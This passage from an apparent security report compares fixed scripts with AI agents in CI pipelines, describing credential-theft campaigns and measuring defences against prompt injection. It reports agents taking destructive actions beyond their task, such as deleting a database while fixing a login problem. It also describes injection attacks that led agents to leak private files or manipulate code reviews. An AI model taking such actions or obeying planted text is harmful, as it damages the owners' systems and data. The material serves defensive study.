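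OWASP, an open community known for its lists of common security risks, released its first list for non-human identities in 2025. The term covers service accounts, API keys and other logins that belong to software. DZone points out that OWASP's other resources deal with applications and APIs in general, not with these identities specifically. The table lists OWASP's ten titles, taken from The Non-Human & AI Identity Podcast's *The OWASP Non-Human Identity (NHI) Top-10 Risks* (2025), with a pipeline example of each.

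| OWASP's title | Example in a CI pipeline |
|---|---|
| Improper offboarding | A former maintainer's token still works |
| Secret leakage | Someone commits a cloud key to the repository |
| Vulnerable third-party identities | An attacker steals the tokens of an app that the team has connected to GitHub |
| Insecure authentication | A job logs in with an outdated method |
| Overprivileged identities | A job that labels issues can also push code |
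| Insecure cloud deployment configurations | A cloud role's trust rule accepts any branch |
| Long-lived secrets | A publishing key never expires |
| Environment isolation | A test job uses the same account as production |
| Reuse of identities | Five unrelated jobs share one role |
| Human use of non-human identities | An engineer borrows a job's key for manual work |

None of the ten titles describes an account whose next action depends on what a stranger has written. The closest is the overprivileged identity, a problem for both scripts and agents.

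Leaked keys are common and often remain valid for years. *OWASP's Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, by the identity-software vendor Aembit, cites GitGuardian's count of nearly 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Of the secrets exposed as far back as 2022, 64 per cent still worked in early 2026. Deleting a key from the code does not help if nobody revokes it at the provider.

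A compromised dependency gives an attacker direct access to a job's credentials because its code runs inside the job. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes an attack on `trivy-action`, a widely used vulnerability scanner for pipelines. Workflows often request an action by its release tag, and anyone who controls the action's repository can move that tag to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 release tags to code that stole credentials and then ran the real scanner, so the workflows appeared to finish normally.

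Script injection can also lead to a malicious release. Trend Micro reports that an attacker used it to start the release pipeline of `elementary-data`, a Python package. The pipeline then signed and published the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it genuine.

After an attacker steals credentials, a team has to find and replace every exposed one, and missing one can let the attacker back in. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected malicious activity from the TanStack attack on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced many of its GitHub workflow tokens. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), the company missed one, and the attackers used it to enter its repositories. Grafana had wrongly concluded that one of its workflows was unaffected.

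The TanStack attack also exposed the GitHub credentials of a developer of Nx Console, an extension for code editors. The attackers published a malicious version of the extension, and after a GitHub employee installed it, they copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories. Each theft supplied the credentials for the next, and no AI operator appears in the published account.

### GhostAction and wfx-loot

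Two campaigns in autumn 2026 show how far an attacker can get with stolen GitHub tokens and ordinary workflows. The first, GhostAction, had already stolen 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories in September 2025. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes how it worked when it returned a year later:

1. The attacker obtained a maintainer's GitHub token, most likely from the records of password-stealing malware or from another leak.
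2. The attacker read the repository's workflow files to learn the names of its secrets.
3. Using the maintainer's identity, the attacker added a workflow disguised as a security audit to the default branch.
4. The workflow sent the secrets to the attacker's server. It also searched the repository's full history for keys that developers had committed by mistake and later deleted.

By 9 October, Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had pushed this workflow to tens of thousands of repositories in two days. One belonged to Henry Wu, the original author of Uber's `athenadriver` project. The attacker used Wu's account to push the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

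Infosecurity Magazine reports that Wu's account had write access to the Uber project because he was its original author, and that the campaign reached repositories inactive for a decade. An old repository can still hold working keys, and its owners are less likely to notice a new workflow there.

The second campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November 2026 with 4,837 hijacked accounts. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request in each target repository to test whether the account could write to it. If it could, the attacker might add a script of about 1,500 lines, usually to an existing workflow. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the script ran in at least 1,806 repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives a later count of about 1,970 confirmed runs.

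The much larger numbers in the news coverage are for other stages of the attack. The security company Aikido found test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, and SafeDep found malicious commits in 8,093. All these counts cover only public repositories, so the full total is probably higher.

Aikido did not establish how the attacker obtained the accounts. StepSecurity later found that some of the tokens belonged to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company. GitHub issues such a token when a user connects their account to Fly.io, and anyone who holds it can act as that user. Those users may have lost control of their repositories even if they protected their passwords well.

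Replacing the stolen secrets is not enough to recover from wfx-loot. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* describes how the script uses stolen credentials to create new ways into the victim's cloud:

- In AWS, it creates permanent access keys and changes a role's trust rule to accept any AWS account.
- In Azure, it adds login rights for workflows in the compromised repository. These workflows can still log in after the owner has replaced every token.

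The owner has to find and remove each of these changes separately. Aikido's figures count repositories, so they don't show how many cloud accounts the script changed.

The attacker also reverted the malicious commit, often within a minute, and deleted the workflow run and its logs. A gap in the workflow's run numbers may be the only sign left on GitHub.

A smaller campaign, Gheist, shows that federated login does not prevent this kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens to create branches containing a malicious workflow. Since July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious runs until a collaborator approves them, but only in public repositories. In private repositories, Wiz found that workflows on the attacker's branches had logged in to AWS roles. A trust rule limited to the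 main branch would have blocked these logins.

None of these campaigns depended on an AI agent, and removing one from an affected pipeline would not have stopped the theft. An attacker who can already change a workflow doesn't need to manipulate an agent, so any risk an agent adds must come mainly from people without that access.

### One role held by a script and by an agent

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that removes expired test servers from its cloud. The job has a ready-made role that permits 400 kinds of action, but it uses only six: it lists the servers, reads their labels, stops the expired ones, deletes them, records the result and sends a notice. The other 394 include reading the customer database and creating access keys.

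Those 394 permissions remain unused as long as nobody changes the script and it has no injection flaw. But an attacker who steals the role's credentials or runs code inside the job can use all 400.

The company now replaces the script with an agent so that customers can ask in a support ticket to keep a test server longer. The agent reads the tickets and uses a shell with the cloud provider's command-line tool. A customer's text can therefore influence which of the 400 actions the agent takes, although the customer has no credentials and cannot run code on the runner.

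| Job | Actions open to someone with its credentials | Actions a ticket could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Script, role with 400 actions | 400 | None, because the script doesn't read tickets |
| Agent with a shell, role with 400 actions | 400 | Up to 400 |
| Agent whose harness allows 20 actions, role with 400 | 400 | Up to 20, if the harness enforces its limit |
| Script, role with six actions | 6 | None, because the script doesn't read tickets |
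| Agent, role with six actions | 6 | Up to 6 |

Reducing the role to six actions removes most, but not all, of the difference in risk. The script deletes only servers labeled as expired, because its code checks the label. The agent can misread a label or accept a false claim in a ticket, and then delete any server the role covers. The company therefore also has to limit which servers the role can delete.

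The number of permitted actions is only one of the differences between the two jobs.

| Property | Fixed script | Agent with the same role |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence it | People who can change its code, dependencies or settings; others only through its defined inputs or a flaw | The same people, plus anyone whose text it reads |
| Which permitted actions it may take | Those its code calls | Any that the harness allows |
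| Whether the team can work out least privilege beforehand | Usually, from the code and test runs | Only for narrow tasks; otherwise partly by trial and error |
| What logs show about cause | The action, which the team can trace to a line of code | The action, but not the reason unless someone has kept the session |
| What revoking the credentials achieves | Stops their use, but not any access an attacker has already created with them | The same, but an agent with new credentials may obey the same text again |

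Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions it needs. A developer can read the script's code and list the six actions it takes. A month of logs would show which actions the agent has needed so far, but a new kind of fault might require another one. If the team leaves that permission out, the job fails when the fault occurs, but if it grants extra permissions in case the agent needs them, text in a ticket might lead the agent to misuse them.

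Cloud logs record the role that deleted a server and the time of the deletion. If a script did it, the team can find the responsible line in the version of the code that ran. If an agent did it, the workflow file may contain only an instruction to remove servers nobody needs. The team also needs the tickets the agent read, its tool requests and the results it received. Even with all of these, the team may not be able to tell which sentence led the agent to delete the server.

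Logs of conventional attacks can leave gaps too. On 14 July 2026, an attacker compromised four npm packages of the AsyncAPI project, which together had more than 3 million downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs concludes in *Compromised Asyncapi Npm Packages* (2026) that the attacker probably used a publicly known pipeline flaw to steal the release bot's credentials. Microsoft is more cautious, saying the logs show that the vulnerable workflow processed the attacker's commit before someone pushed changes as the bot, but not how that person got the credentials. With an agent, a team can face this uncertainty even when nobody has stolen anything.

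The right first response to a stolen key is to revoke it. Replacing the key doesn't help if the agent deleted a server because of instructions in a stranger's ticket, since the stranger never had the key. The team then has to stop the agent, find the ticket and reduce the agent's permissions.

### The argument from unused permissions

The example relies on an argument with three premises:

1. A fixed script uses only the permissions that its code calls.
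2. An agent may use any permission that its credentials carry and its harness allows.
3. Outsiders' text can affect which of these permissions the agent uses.

An outsider may therefore be able to use permissions that a script would have left unused, without stealing a key or running code on the runner.

The first premise holds only while the script works as its author intended. An attacker who changes the script or exploits a flaw in it can also use permissions the script normally doesn't. The second premise depends on the harness. A well-enforced list of allowed tools can keep an agent from using most of its role's permissions, although researchers repeatedly found ways around such lists in 2026.

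The successful prompt injections on live GitHub workflows support the third premise, which holds even if the agent rarely obeys.

GitLost demonstrates the conclusion most clearly, because Levi got an agent to read a private repository without stealing a credential or running his own code. A script that posted a fixed reply to each new issue could have held the same credential for years without reading a private file.

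The argument also applies when there is no attacker. In a mistaken attempt to fix a login problem, an agent at PocketOS used the deletion rights of a token meant for managing web domains.

However, the conclusion is only about what an outsider can reach, not how often attacks succeed or how risky a pipeline is overall. A script with a permanent administrator key can easily be more dangerous than an agent that can only read issues.

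### Script injection and compromised dependencies

One objection is that ordinary attacks already give outsiders this level of access. Script injection needs only text from a stranger, and a malicious dependency can use everything the job can access. Both attacks also give the attacker more control than prompt injection does, because the attacker's code runs exactly as written. OpenAI made a similar point when it told NVIDIA that a hostile instruction file added little to the danger of a malicious dependency.

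Recent attacks support this view. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) attributes five compromises to the `pull_request_target` and `issue_comment` events, which tied for the most common root cause. Google describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that has exploited `pull_request_target` and compromised packages. The group profits by selling the data it steals or working with extortion gangs, and it doesn't need to manipulate an AI agent to do so.

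The worst outcome is the same with or without an agent, because a job that runs malicious code can lose every credential within reach. But attacks have different starting conditions. Script injection requires a mistake in the workflow, which a maintainer can remove for good by handling untrusted text as data. An attack through a dependency requires control over a package or an action that the job uses.

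Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so an attacker can still manipulate an agent that answers strangers' issues, even when the workflow has no injection flaw and every dependency is sound. How much risk this adds depends on the project. In a private repository where only trusted staff write what the agent reads, a compromised dependency may be the greater concern. If a public repository replaces a script that ignores the wording of issues with an agent that reads them, every GitHub user gains some influence over a job they couldn't affect before.

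### An agent's ability to refuse

An agent can sometimes recognize that a request is harmful, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it refused to follow a hostile CLAUDE.md. A script cannot, so if someone added a command to delete the customer database, the runner would execute it. On this view, an agent's judgement can make a pipeline safer than a script would.

An agent has an advantage over a script where the model makes the decision, because it might notice that a ticket asks for the wrong server to be deleted or that a maintainer's own request would destroy production. A script has only the checks its author thought of. Newer models also resist injected instructions much better than those of 2025, so the third premise is weaker for them.

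But a refusal is less dependable than a permission limit, which the cloud provider enforces no matter how the attacker words the request. The team also cannot tell from the workflow file how likely the agent is to refuse, and that likelihood may change with the next model.

Refusal also doesn't stop code that never passes through the model. If wfx-loot had added its script to a workflow containing an AI operator, the runner would have executed the script even if the agent would have refused to. Refusal doesn't prevent honest mistakes either, because an agent that mistakes another server for a test server has no reason to refuse to delete it.

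An agent's ability to refuse strangers' instructions is a poor reason to replace a script that already does its job safely, because the script does not read such instructions. If a task requires judgement about outsiders' text, a team should prefer a model that refuses more reliably, but it still has to plan for cases in which the model complies.

### Whether the fault is ordinary misconfiguration

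The third objection is that the problem in the example is a badly configured role, not the agent. A job that needs six actions should not have permission for 400, whatever software it runs. Amazon took this position on the Kiro outage.

The objection holds for narrow tasks. The team can work out the permissions that an agent needs to label issues as precisely as it could for a script. If that agent can also push code, someone has made the ordinary mistake of granting too much access, and removing the extra permissions will fix it.

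Describing an agent's excess permissions as a misconfiguration is less convincing when its task is open-ended, such as "investigate and fix failed deployments". A script's code shows which permissions it doesn't need, but nothing equivalent exists for this agent. Permission to restart a database may be unnecessary for 99 failures and essential for the next, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether the agent should have it.

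An unnecessary permission in a script's role can remain harmless for years unless someone compromises the job or steals its credentials, but an agent can misuse the same permission from its first run, either by mistake or by following instructions in text it reads. A team that replaces a script with an agent should review the role's permissions, even if they have never caused trouble.

### Official guidance on agent identity

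Government bodies began to address these differences in 2026, but their work is at an early stage. The draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, but doesn't offer an answer. The lack of an answer supports the view that the problem is more than careless configuration.

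The draft also includes questions about whether an agent's identity should last for only one task, how to connect its actions to the person who authorized them, and how to record its intent in tamper-evident logs. One proposed test case is a deployment pipeline that uses AI agents. The candidate standards include OpenID Connect, which pipelines already use for federated login, and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

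These standards can establish which agent made a request, but that would not have stopped GitLost, because the agent could have proved its identity and still published the private file. In the draft, Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which is more useful against this kind of attack. An access system could then refuse to open a private repository during any session in which the agent has read a stranger's issue.

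The first phase would focus on agents inside organizations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. Public-facing agents might come later, so it is unclear how much the project would help an open-source maintainer whose agent answers strangers. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a 10 November conference session on the next steps.

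On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that organizations never give agents broad or unrestricted access and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to consider other solutions for repetitive work, where a fixed script is often suitable.

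An invented example in the guidance closely matches the argument from unused permissions. A company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to most of each machine's files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions let it delete the logs, even though patching never required that access.

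In another invented example, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The company checked the agent's permissions only when installing it, and other agents have since begun to rely on its output.

The agencies recommend handling agents within existing security frameworks, since many of the threats are the same, but warn that rules designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. Both points fit the evidence from pipelines, where stolen tokens cause large-scale damage and an agent lets more people influence a job.

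Taken literally, the guidance rules out an unattended agent that deploys to production or holds a publishing key. It permits an agent that labels issues, though a team can't judge the risk from the task alone. Cline's agent only answered issues, but it shared a cache with a job that could publish Cline's software.

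## What each protection stops and what it costs

Many protections are available for agents that work on strangers' contributions, but most of them take away something the agent uses. Isbarov and colleagues measured both the protection and the loss in agents that review pull requests.

### Nine attacks and five harmless tasks

The test used nine of the eleven GitInject attacks and left out the two that arrive through issues. Four of the nine make a reviewer overlook a flaw, four steal credentials, and one only runs up the model bill. To see what the agents could still do, the researchers also gave them five harmless tasks, such as checking a security fix or spotting outdated documentation. They ran every attack and task five times under each configuration.

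| Configuration | Attacks that still work | Tasks still completed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| The checkout step doesn't save the workflow token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the billing attack |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Manipulated reviews, the billing attack |
| No Markdown files in the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks through pull request text, the billing attack |
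| The three protections above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A review manipulated through pull request text, the billing attack |
| Only trusted authors' pull requests start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None of the nine |
| All four protections | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of the nine |
| The agent can advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, except that the agent can't merge |

The checkout action's `persist-credentials: false` setting was the only protection that had no drawback. It keeps the workflow token out of the repository's Git configuration. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the action, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the key used to call the model.

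Restricting the tools prevented the one task that needed a shell. Removing Markdown files also prevented one task, and all three protections together prevented only one, so the first two must have blocked the same task unless combining the protections somehow restored one. Five tasks give only a very rough estimate of the loss. Even if they were a random sample of a project's work, losing one in five would be compatible with a true loss of 4 to 62 per cent.

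The author filter stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from people outside the trusted list. Isbarov and colleagues attribute this perfect score to their choice of attacks, since the filter does not stop a hostile instruction file that the project has already merged. The filter also blocks automatic review of newcomers' pull requests, which may be the ones maintainers most want help with.

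Removing the agent's permission to merge stopped none of the nine attacks, because the test counted a misleading review as a success whether or not the agent could merge the change. This scoring understates how much the limit helps a team whose maintainers read every change before merging. The scoring is fair for the credential attacks, which don't require a merge.

All these results apply to fixed attacks. Restricting tools blocked the commands GitInject used to read credentials, but Isbarov and colleagues don't claim that it blocks every other way to reach credentials. In 2026, researchers got past the vendors' command lists by adapting their attacks to each restriction.

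### Why a manipulated review survives limits on tools

An agent has to read a key and publish it to steal it, so a rule can prevent the theft by forbidding either action. An attacker can manipulate a review just by getting the agent to leave out a warning, which requires no tool beyond those the agent already needs for reviewing, so there is no extra tool to remove.

Skipping pull requests that change only instruction files doesn't help, since an attacker can include an ordinary code change. A workflow can reject every pull request that edits CLAUDE.md, but that also blocks useful corrections to the project's guidance.

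Removing all Markdown files works against these attacks because the agent never receives the planted rule. It also hides the project's documentation from the agent, and it misses instructions in other formats, such as Gemini CLI's custom commands. Restoring the maintainers' version of each instruction file should be less disruptive because the agent keeps the documentation and the real project rules. GitInject's comparison did not include this option.

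A conventional code scanner is a useful second check. If it has a rule against unsafe token comparisons, it will report them regardless of what CLAUDE.md contains, as long as the contributor can't change the scanner's settings. But it finds only the kinds of flaws its rules cover, and teams often add an AI reviewer to find the others.

Restricted tools and clean instruction files do not help when a misleading instruction is in the pull request's description. The team then depends on the model to ignore the instruction and on a person to read the code.

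### Passing an issue number instead of its text

Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to give the agent only an issue's number. The text a stranger wrote in the issue then reaches the agent as a tool result, which developers train models to trust less, but the agent can still follow an instruction in that text.

Changing a workflow so that the agent fetches text during the run can make the workflow look safer than it is. The analyser TaintAWI doesn't follow text fetched this way, so its warning disappears even if the agent reads the same hostile text with the same shell access and credentials.

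Fetching the text also requires a tool, a connection to GitHub and usually a token, none of which is needed if the text is already in the prompt. For a small task such as labelling, it is therefore safer to paste the text into a call to a model without tools than to give an agent with a shell the number and let it fetch the text. Passing only the number makes more sense when the agent needs tools anyway.

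### An agent that proposes and a script that decides

A stronger design limits what the model's output can change, in case the model follows a stranger's instructions. The model runs in a job with read-only access and outputs a proposal in a fixed format, such as a list of labels. A separate job, which runs no model, checks the proposal against the maintainers' rules and, if it passes, makes the change with its own token.

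For a small task, a team can count every possible outcome, which is impossible for an agent with a shell. With 20 permitted labels and at most three per issue, there are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 possible results, including no label. A stranger with complete control of the model can only choose among these results.

The script has to check every value it uses, including the issue number, which Google's example workflow for Gemini left unchecked. It is safest to take the number from GitHub's event data, because the model then can't choose it. Wang and colleagues also want the makers of AI actions to offer restricted output types, such as a validated set of labels, so that workflow authors don't each have to write the checks.

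Free text is harder to check. A script can limit a comment's length and remove its links, but it can't tell whether the comment is true. If the proposal is a code change, a script can reject edits to workflow files, build scripts and instruction files, and a job without secrets can run the tests. These checks leave fewer ways to do harm, but someone still has to decide whether the change is right.

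### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divide the work

GitHub built this separation into Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that assumes the agent will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. A run proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The workflow checks the role of the person who triggered it and cleans up the incoming text.
2. The agent starts in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall controls its internet access.
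3. The agent calls its model through a proxy, which holds the model key in a separate container. Another container holds the credentials for the agent's tools.
4. When the agent asks to post a comment or open a pull request, the system stores the request without carrying it out.
5. After the agent has exited, fixed rules check the stored requests. They allow only the kinds of change that the workflow's author has listed, up to a set number, such as three pull requests per run. They also remove secrets and unwanted content such as links.
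6. A detection job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes before anything takes effect, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains.

This design addresses a weakness that the Comment and Control attacks exploited, where an agent's commands could read keys from neighbouring processes, by keeping the keys in other containers. The detection job is a less certain protection because it uses an AI model to judge output that an attacker may have shaped, and the attacker can try to mislead that model too.

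GitHub describes keeping secrets from an agent as a trade-off between security and usefulness. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and other programs that the workflow has installed on the runner, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. A credential file is hidden from the agent only if it is in a covered folder. Wiz found that Google Cloud's login action writes its credential file into the job's working directory, which a coding agent normally needs to see.

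By default, these workflows also ignore pull requests from forks, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. A workflow's author can allow particular forks or all of them. Like an author filter, the default leaves outside contributors without automatic review.

The separation protects a project from unwanted changes, but anything the agent can read may end up in its output. In GitLost, such an agent copied a private README into a public comment. Posting one comment was a permitted action, and an ordinary README contains no key for a filter to recognize.

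Fixed formats also slow leaks. A choice among 1,351 sets of labels conveys about 10 bits, so leaking a 2,000-character file through labels would take roughly 1,500 issues, whereas a single free-text comment can publish the whole file. Denying the agent access to private repositories is the more direct remedy.

In March 2026, four months before Levi published GitLost, GitHub announced plans for controls based on whether a repository is public and on the role of the person who wrote an issue or comment. Such a rule could stop an agent from opening private files after reading a stranger's issue. It would also prevent the agent from answering a legitimate question that requires those files.

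### GitHub's plans for ordinary workflows

Most agents run in ordinary workflows without these containers and staged changes. GitHub's security roadmap for Actions, also from March 2026, includes several protections that would apply to them:

- A firewall for outgoing connections will run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker who controls the whole machine can't switch it off. Teams can first record their normal traffic and then block everything else. GitHub aimed to have a public preview six to nine months after the announcement.
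- Scoped secrets will be available only to a particular branch, environment or workflow. A workflow that someone has added or modified without approval won't receive them.
- A lock file will fix the exact version of every action in a workflow, including actions that other actions call. An attacker who moves a release tag, as in the attack on `trivy-action`, would then no longer change what the workflow runs.

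GitHub's central rules on who may start workflows entered public preview in June. Before enforcing a rule, administrators can use evaluation mode to see which runs it would have blocked.

The firewall can restrict the type of web request as well as the destination. Allowing only read requests doesn't fully prevent leaks, because a Claude Code flaw involving download counts let an attacker receive secrets through them alone. Scoped secrets leave a similar gap, because any secret the agent's workflow is allowed to use still reaches the job that a stranger's issue can influence.

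These plans mainly address stolen accounts, compromised actions and careless triggers, which are problems with or without an agent. They would limit what a steered agent can reach, but they don't check whether its comment or code change is honest.

### Limits at the cloud provider

Cloud limits apply to everything the agent does, including its mistakes. Temporary credentials are the most familiar of these limits, but they mostly help after the run, and an agent can do damage before they expire. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

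Wiz advises against putting an AI action in the same workflow as a login action that leaves credentials on disk. A separate job on another runner keeps the credential files away from the agent, as long as the agent can't change the code or files that the other job uses.

For changes to infrastructure, a team can divide the work between a role that plans and a role that applies:

1. The agent edits the Terraform configuration on a branch and has no cloud role.
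2. A planning job takes a role that can only read. It compares the configuration with the existing resources and saves the resulting plan.
3. A script refuses any plan that would delete or replace a database or another protected resource.
4. A maintainer reviews the remaining changes.
5. A separate job takes the role that can write and carries out exactly the saved plan.

At DataTalks.Club, the script in the third step would have found the production database in the plan. The planning role still carries risk, because Terraform's state file can contain passwords and a configuration can make Terraform run other programs while it plans. The planning job should therefore have no access to secrets that the configuration's author isn't allowed to see. The team also has to maintain two roles and make a new plan if the cloud resources change while the old one waits for review.

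Deletion protection makes the provider reject requests to delete a resource until someone turns the protection off. It stops an agent only if the agent's role can't change that setting. It also adds a step to cleaning up old test databases, so some teams will want it only in production.

Teams should keep backups in a separate account where the agent's role has no permissions. PocketOS lost its most accessible backups along with its database because both were on the same volume. A separate copy takes up extra storage, and restoring it loses any changes made since the last backup. It also can't undo data theft. Teams should practise restoring the copy, since an untested backup may not work.

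Network limits can stop an agent on a team's own cloud machine from contacting the metadata service or internal systems unrelated to its task. Somebody has to keep the list of approved addresses up to date. The list usually has to include GitHub, where an agent can still publish what it has read.

Spending caps limit the billing attack in GitInject, which worked in every configuration without an author filter. The attacker fills a pull request's description up to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters, about 22,100 tokens, and gets the agent to write a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, each such pull request cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. The researchers estimate that 100 of them would cost between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time.

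A spending cap limits the loss, but an attacker can use up the budget and block other contributors' reviews. With a cap of $20 a day, 18 successful attacks would stop reviews until the next day. A separate model key for each repository keeps the interruption from spreading to other repositories. The workflow can also reject very long descriptions before calling the model, though it would reject some legitimate ones too. In the cloud, a quota on the number of servers is a firmer limit than a budget alert, which by itself only notifies someone of the spending.

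### Human approval and habituation

A person can approve an agent's work at several points, and the choice affects both the protection and the workload.

| Point of approval | What a refusal prevents | What the person may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Every attack on that run, including the model bill | Hidden text, and how the agent will respond to visible text |
| Before a proposed change takes effect | The change | A warning the agent left out, or data it has already sent elsewhere |
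| Before a merge or deployment | The release of a bad change | A subtle flaw, or a credential the agent has already leaked |

Isbarov and colleagues treat requiring a maintainer's approval before the run as a different kind of service rather than a defence for the automated service, and they report no success rate for it. Requiring approval protects a project only when the maintainer refuses the run.

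If 30 outside pull requests arrive each day and a maintainer spends three minutes checking each, approval takes an hour and a half a day. Requiring approval makes little sense for an issue labeller, because the maintainer could add the label in the time it takes to read the issue and approve the run.

Approval can become less effective over time because a maintainer who has approved hundreds of harmless runs may stop reading closely. An attacker needs only one careless approval. We don't know how quickly this happens in pipelines. Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev allowed the deletion because the agent's explanation sounded sensible.

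Requests should therefore be rare and show concrete effects. "Delete the production database" is easier to judge than an agent's statement that it will clean up duplicates. A script should produce this description from the actual plan, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as its action.

The agent should read the same text that was approved. Claude Code Action's code, which Wiz examined, helps by removing hidden comments and invisible characters from GitHub content before the model receives it. But if the agent fetches an issue by number after the approval, it may read text that the author has since edited. Saving the approved version and giving the agent that copy prevents this.

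### The issue labeller, redesigned

The main weakness of OpenAI's full issue labeller is that an agent with a shell reads strangers' text on a machine where an API key is in use. Labelling needs no shell, so a redesigned version can remove most of this risk:

1. The workflow starts when anyone opens an issue, so the later steps have to assume hostile text.
2. The first job doesn't check out the repository. Its runner therefore has no instruction files from the project and no workflow token in the Git settings. The job has no cloud role, and its workflow token has no write permissions.
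3. An ordinary script takes the title and body from the event data, removes hidden text and cuts the body to a fixed length. It passes the text to the model as data and doesn't insert it into a shell command.
4. The workflow calls a model without tools. The request uses a model key that belongs to this workflow alone and has a daily spending limit. The model can't read the key, because it has no way to open files or run commands.
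5. The model returns only a list of label names. The job passes the list to the next job as an output and shares no files or cache with it.
6. The second job starts on a fresh runner and runs no model. Its workflow token can write to issues and do nothing else.
7. A script in this job compares every name with a fixed list in the workflow file and accepts at most three. The list leaves out labels that control other automation, such as one that delays a release or marks a change as safe to merge.
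8. The script adds the accepted labels to the issue that started the run. If the answer has the wrong format, it adds a "needs triage" label and stops without calling the model again.

A stranger who fully controls the model's answer can now put the wrong labels on their own issue, but only permitted ones. They can also open many issues and use up the day's budget, after which a maintainer has to label new ones by hand. The same limits apply if the model misclassifies a report without an attack.

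The project loses some quality in return, because the model can't search the code to find out which component has failed, look for duplicate reports or ask the author a question. A script can supply some of the missing information, such as a list of components with short descriptions. If the team later decides the model needs to read the code, a read-only tool for that one public repository is a much smaller addition than a general shell.

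Agents with broader tasks need a combination of protections. The table compares how well the main ones guard against hostile text, hostile instruction files, harm that spreads between jobs, and the agent's own mistakes.

| Protection | Outsiders' text | Instruction files | Leaks between jobs | Agent's mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saved token after checkout | Protects one copy of the token | Protects one copy of the token | Little effect | Little effect | None in GitInject's test |
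| Trusted authors only | Blocks runs that outsiders start, but not text a maintainer asks the agent to read | Blocks outsiders' unmerged files | Fewer people can start the chain | No effect | Outsiders get no automatic service |
| Restricted tools | Limits actions, but not false judgements | Limits actions, but not false judgements | Limits what the agent can leave for later jobs | Limits the damage | Some tasks fail |
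| Maintainers' versions of instruction files | No effect | Blocks unmerged files | Helps if every stage restores them | No effect | The list of files needs constant updating |
| Read-only agent and a separate checked write | Limits changes, but not leaks through free text | Same as for outsiders' text | Strong if the script checks every value | Limits changes | Works best for narrow tasks |
| No shared cache or files before a release | No effect on the agent | Removes files left by earlier jobs | Closes these two routes | Keeps faulty files out of the release | Slower builds |
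| Narrow cloud role with deletion protection | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Helps if later jobs' roles are narrow too | Limits the damage | Some legitimate repairs fail |
| Backups under another account | Restore data, but don't undo theft | Restore data, but don't undo theft | Restore data, but don't recall a release | Restore data | Storage and the most recent changes |
| Human approval | Depends on what the person notices | Helps if the person checks these files | Can stop a release | Can stop a visible mistake | Delay and habituation |
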